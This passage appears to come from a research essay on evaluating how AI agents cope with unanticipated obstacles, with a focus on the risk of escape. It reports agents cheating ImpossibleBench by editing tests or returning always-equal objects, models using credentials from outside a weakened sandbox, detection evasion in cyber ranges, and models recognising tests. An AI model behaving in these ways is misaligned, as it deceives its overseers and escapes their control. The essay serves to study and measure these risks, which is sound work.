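In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON, a programme to build AI that could cope with new situations. Agents played a series of games in settings such as Monopoly and a clone of Angry Birds, and at some unannounced point a rule changed permanently. Some teams built the agents and others invented the changes, so the builders could not prepare for any particular one. Evaluators scored whether the agent noticed the change and how well it played afterwards. Keeping the two groups of teams separate is still a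 good idea, though SAIL-ON's agents were mostly specialised game players.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Meta built for language models. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Events happen whether or not the agent does anything, and the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In another, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

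GPT-5 passed 79.6% of the search tasks and 40.4% of those on adapting to changes. It passed none of the timed tasks, mostly because it thought for too long. When the testers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, it passed 34.4%. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 96.2% of the search tasks, 55.0% of those on adapting and 4.4% of the timed tasks. The published overall scores (42.1% for GPT-5 and 56.4% for GPT-5.5) make the improvement look larger than it is, because GPT-5.5's score averages only five of the seven groups of tasks. GPT-5 averaged 48.2% on those five. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

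In the Kaida task, the user's instructions mention that she may change the plan, so her reply tests whether the agent keeps watching for a change it was told might come, not whether it can handle an unanticipated obstacle. Gaia2 has a separate group of tasks with less predictable obstacles, in which tools fail at random and spam arrives while the agent is working. GPT-5 passed 35.4% of these.

Yang and colleagues' software automatically adds a surprising, relevant event to an existing task, such as another guest booking the hotel room that the agent has just found free. The agent may get full, partial or no notice of the event. The software can also check that a solution to the original task now fails and that an adapted one succeeds. Because each task exists with and without the change, researchers can directly compare an agent's performance on the two versions.

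Changes can also build up from one task to the next. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) alters a large collection of tools over time, so that procedures an agent has learned go out of date. The best model or harness tested completed 42.3% of the tasks. Existing methods for learning reusable skills helped at first, but did not consistently help agents adapt as the tools changed. An escaped agent that passed its notes on to its copies might have the same problem whenever defenders changed something.

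### Breaking tools on purpose

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price in euros, that use simulated tools. They ran each task once with everything working and four more times with different faults. Some faults are visible, such as a tool returning an error code. Others are hidden, such as a shop's system reporting a negative number of items in stock.

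| Fault | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Complete the task | 70% |
| Visible, temporary | Try again | 67% |
| Visible, permanent | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 27% |
| Hidden, temporary | Notice the fault and try again | 17% |
| Hidden, permanent | Notice the fault, then use another tool or stop | 14% |

GPT-5.5 had the practised skill of trying again after an error message, but it did much worse when it had to doubt a result that looked normal. A defender who feeds an intruder false information would be relying on this weakness.

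But part of the weakness is easy to fix, because anyone who writes a harness can warn the model that tools might fail and advise it on how to recover. When Zhu and colleagues did this, GPT-5.5's average across the four faults rose from 31% to 44%. Using a larger model seems to help less. Among the six open-weight models tested, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 5 points in the rate of recovery.

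### Two agents that both score 80%

A useful test should report success before and after the change, how long the agent takes to recover, and the share of obstacles it passes without human help. For the second of these, Zhu and colleagues count tool calls. If the shortest route from the fault to the end of the task takes $c^*$ calls and the agent takes $c$, the cost of a successful recovery is

$$1-\frac{c^*}{c}$$

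An agent that takes ten calls where four would do gets a penalty of 0.6, and one that fails gets a penalty of 1. Zhu and colleagues count stopping as a recovery when no route remains. This makes sense for testing an office assistant, but someone assessing the risk of escape should count it separately, because an agent that stops has not overcome the obstacle.

Suppose agents A and B each succeed at renting a server 80% of the time. The hosting company then adds a new kind of identity check, and A's success rate falls to 70% while B's falls to 20%.

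| Figure | A | B | What it tells a risk assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success before the change | 80% | 80% | How well the agent does when nobody interferes |
| Success after the change | 70% | 20% | How well it does on meeting this obstacle |
| Share of success kept | 88% | 25% | Roughly, its chance of passing one such obstacle |
| Chance of passing five such obstacles in a row | 51% | 0.1% | How long it might last if defenders keep changing things |
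| Chance of at least one success in ten tries | Over 99.9% | 89% | What happens if failed attempts cost it nothing |

The third row is the second divided by the first, which assumes that only the check changed. The last two rows assume that obstacles or tries are independent, which is often untrue for copies of one model.

From the first row alone, the agents look equally dangerous, and for a company that never changes its defences they are. B succeeds only 20% of the time against an active opponent, but the last row shows why that rate is not safe when nobody is counting failures. RepliBench scored models on whether they succeeded at least once in ten attempts for much the same reason.

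The other measures can also change how risky A and B look. If A gets past the check in ten minutes and B takes a day, an administrator who reads the logs every evening might catch only B. If B's success rate rises to 65% once a person explains the check, B is a much bigger risk with an accomplice than alone. Sample size also matters, because with 50 tasks before the change and 50 different ones after it, A's ten-point fall could easily be luck, but B's sixty-point fall could not.

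Zhu and colleagues found something similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.5 with the working tools (77% to 70%) but lower with the broken ones (22% to 31%). With the warning, Sonnet scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 44%.

### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, if a correct program should return 2, the altered test passes only if the program returns 3. The agent is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes must have cheated.

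GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of software-repair tasks in which a single test was wrong, and on 54% of a set in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with a single wrong test, it cheated on 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that changed their answer depending on how many times a test had called them, or that returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

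In some runs, the researchers let the agents stop and flag the task for a person. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option changed Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. All these models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because OpenAI's agents faced the same sort of situation in July 2026, in a test nobody had planned.

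### Networks with and without defenders

AISI's simulated company networks, including the one with the 32-step attack, are called cyber ranges. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview also solved a range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range yet, which has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no way in planted by its designers. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

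A range without a planted route is a better test of adaptability because the model can't have memorised a published solution, though it may know every technique it uses. A set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which weakens the result a little. Constantin (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's safeguards were also off. This matters for predicting what customers could do with the model, but not for judging what the model can do.

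The bigger limitation is that Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, had no defenders. According to AISI, agents in its ranges also face no penalty for setting off alerts, so they can try every possible way in without trying to avoid detection.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) adds AI defenders to the network that close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond while the attack is under way. Depending on the scenario, the AI attacker reached 41% to 100% of its goals without the defenders and 0% to 55% with them. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to none.

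Results like these may not show that an adaptive opponent stops an AI, because the defenders were also repairing the network. If they closed every way in within the first few minutes, the attacker's failure doesn't measure how well it adapts. A better test would confirm that a route remained after each defensive move, much as Zhu and colleagues list every valid way around a broken tool. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell cybersecurity products or training, so independent tests would help.

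The quality of the defender made a big difference. In an enterprise scenario, a small specialised model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did. But the small model failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Some testers directly measure an agent's ability to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. Astra was also far better than Sol at Zero Energy and ARC-AGI-3. On evasion, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Evasion seems to be a partly separate ability, and it is probably the one that matters most for an agent that people are trying to find.

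### Why a long task is not a new one

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI cites METR results that imply the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI's own estimates for hacking tasks are close to that.

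A task can be long without containing anything new. Retyping 2,000 customer addresses takes a person days, while getting past one unexplained sign-up check might take ten minutes. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to meet a new obstacle, so a model that couldn't handle any would probably have a short time horizon. But a model's time horizon could also grow for reasons other than getting better at handling new obstacles.

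Suppose that new obstacles come up at random, $\lambda$ of them per hour, and the agent gets past each one with probability $q$. The chance that nothing stops it for $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda(1-q)t}$, so its time horizon is

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda(1-q)}$$

If an agent meets one new obstacle every two hours and has a 50% chance of passing each, its horizon is about 2.8 hours. Training that makes half of those obstacles familiar doubles the horizon to 5.5 hours, and so does raising the agent's chance of passing a new obstacle to 75%. An assessor who knew only the horizon could not tell which change had occurred.

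An opponent could shorten an agent's time horizon by creating unfamiliar obstacles. If a defender creates five new obstacles an hour that neither agent has practised, the agent with broader practice has a horizon of about 17 minutes, and the more adaptable one has a horizon of 33 minutes. Time horizons help predict how much work an agent can do unattended, but a risk assessor would also want to know how they shrink when someone interferes.

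### Could it, or would it?

An agent may find a forbidden way around an obstacle and decide not to use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened its models' sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

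Each of these rates combines two things:

$$P(\text{crosses the line})=P(\text{finds a way})\times P(\text{uses it}\mid\text{finds it})$$

A model that always finds a way out but uses it 3.1% of the time would score 3.1%, the same as a model that finds one 5% of the time and then uses it 62% of the time. The first is very capable and mostly restrained, while the second would become dangerous as soon as it got better at finding ways out.

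Mythos 5's result helps tell these apart. It crossed the line in 39% of scenarios, so at least that many probably contained a way out that a model could find. Mythos 5.2 is newer and better at finding software flaws, so it probably could have found most of them too. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore good evidence that the newer model is less willing, at least in this test, but not that it is less able. The fall could also have happened because Mythos 5.2 suspected a test, since Anthropic found that it said it might be in one more often than other recent Claude models did.

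The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance. Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model to show otherwise. It would also be wrong to multiply 3.1% by the number of tasks Mythos 5.2 does for customers, because most real sandboxes are not deliberately weakened and most real tasks don't tempt the model to leave.

Evaluators can measure ability and willingness separately by running the same task with different permissions. Zhong and colleagues came close to this by varying their instructions. On a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one set of instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test, though it was able to cheat in both cases. In a sandbox, testers could first tell the model that it may use any route out, then forbid it to escape. The first result would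 be a lower limit on ability, since the model might still deliberately underperform.

### What can make the results misleading?

A test's obstacles may no longer be unanticipated if developers train agents on them. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 so that developers can use it for reinforcement learning, and they expect future models to solve it. Agents can also look up answers during a test, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw some retrieve published solutions. Keeping the tasks private helps, but developers can still train agents on the same kinds of changes.

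An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a better test would hold back whole kinds of change, not just individual tasks. They trained a small model on tasks that changed partway through, then tested it on travel planning in which prices, preferences and tools could change. The model completed 72.4% of the test tasks before training and 87.1% after training on three kinds of change. When they left out changes to what the user wanted, but trained on the same number of examples, it completed only 50.4%. Holding back whole kinds of change requires developers to disclose which kinds they trained on, or outsiders to invent new ones, as in SAIL-ON.

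A change that surprises the tester may be familiar to the model. Before the test, testers could describe the changed situation to a separate copy of the model and ask what it would do. If the copy immediately gives the right answer, the change is probably a variant of something familiar. Testers can also build changes from software or security notices that appeared after the model's training ended, as with some of the flaws that Guan and colleagues' worm exploited. Neither method proves that an obstacle is new to the model, but both would remove many that are not.

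**Models that recognise tests.** AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model considers this during real tasks. If it does so in 90% of them, its suspicion is only slightly more common in tests than in real use, and its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide.

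Testers could measure that second rate by replaying recorded sessions from real use, with permission, and changing one detail partway through. They could also report results separately for runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, although a model may suspect something without writing it down.

Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work. Those changes seem clearly right, but restricted internet access probably gives a model one more clue that it is being tested. Simulating the outside world convincingly would avoid this conflict between safety and realism, but it would be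 expensive.

**Few tests include human baselines.** A fall in an AI's success rate from 80% to 20% would look much worse if skilled people fell to 75% than if they fell to 30%. Froger and colleagues found that an average human annotator could solve every Gaia2 task, though more slowly than any of the models, partly because people had to use an unfamiliar interface. For hacking, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human participants.

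For a network with defenders, the ideal comparison would give skilled human attackers the same tools, time limit and surprises as the agents. This would be expensive, because each person can meet a given surprise only once. It would also need skilled human defenders, since a company that loses control of an AI will probably have people deciding how to respond.
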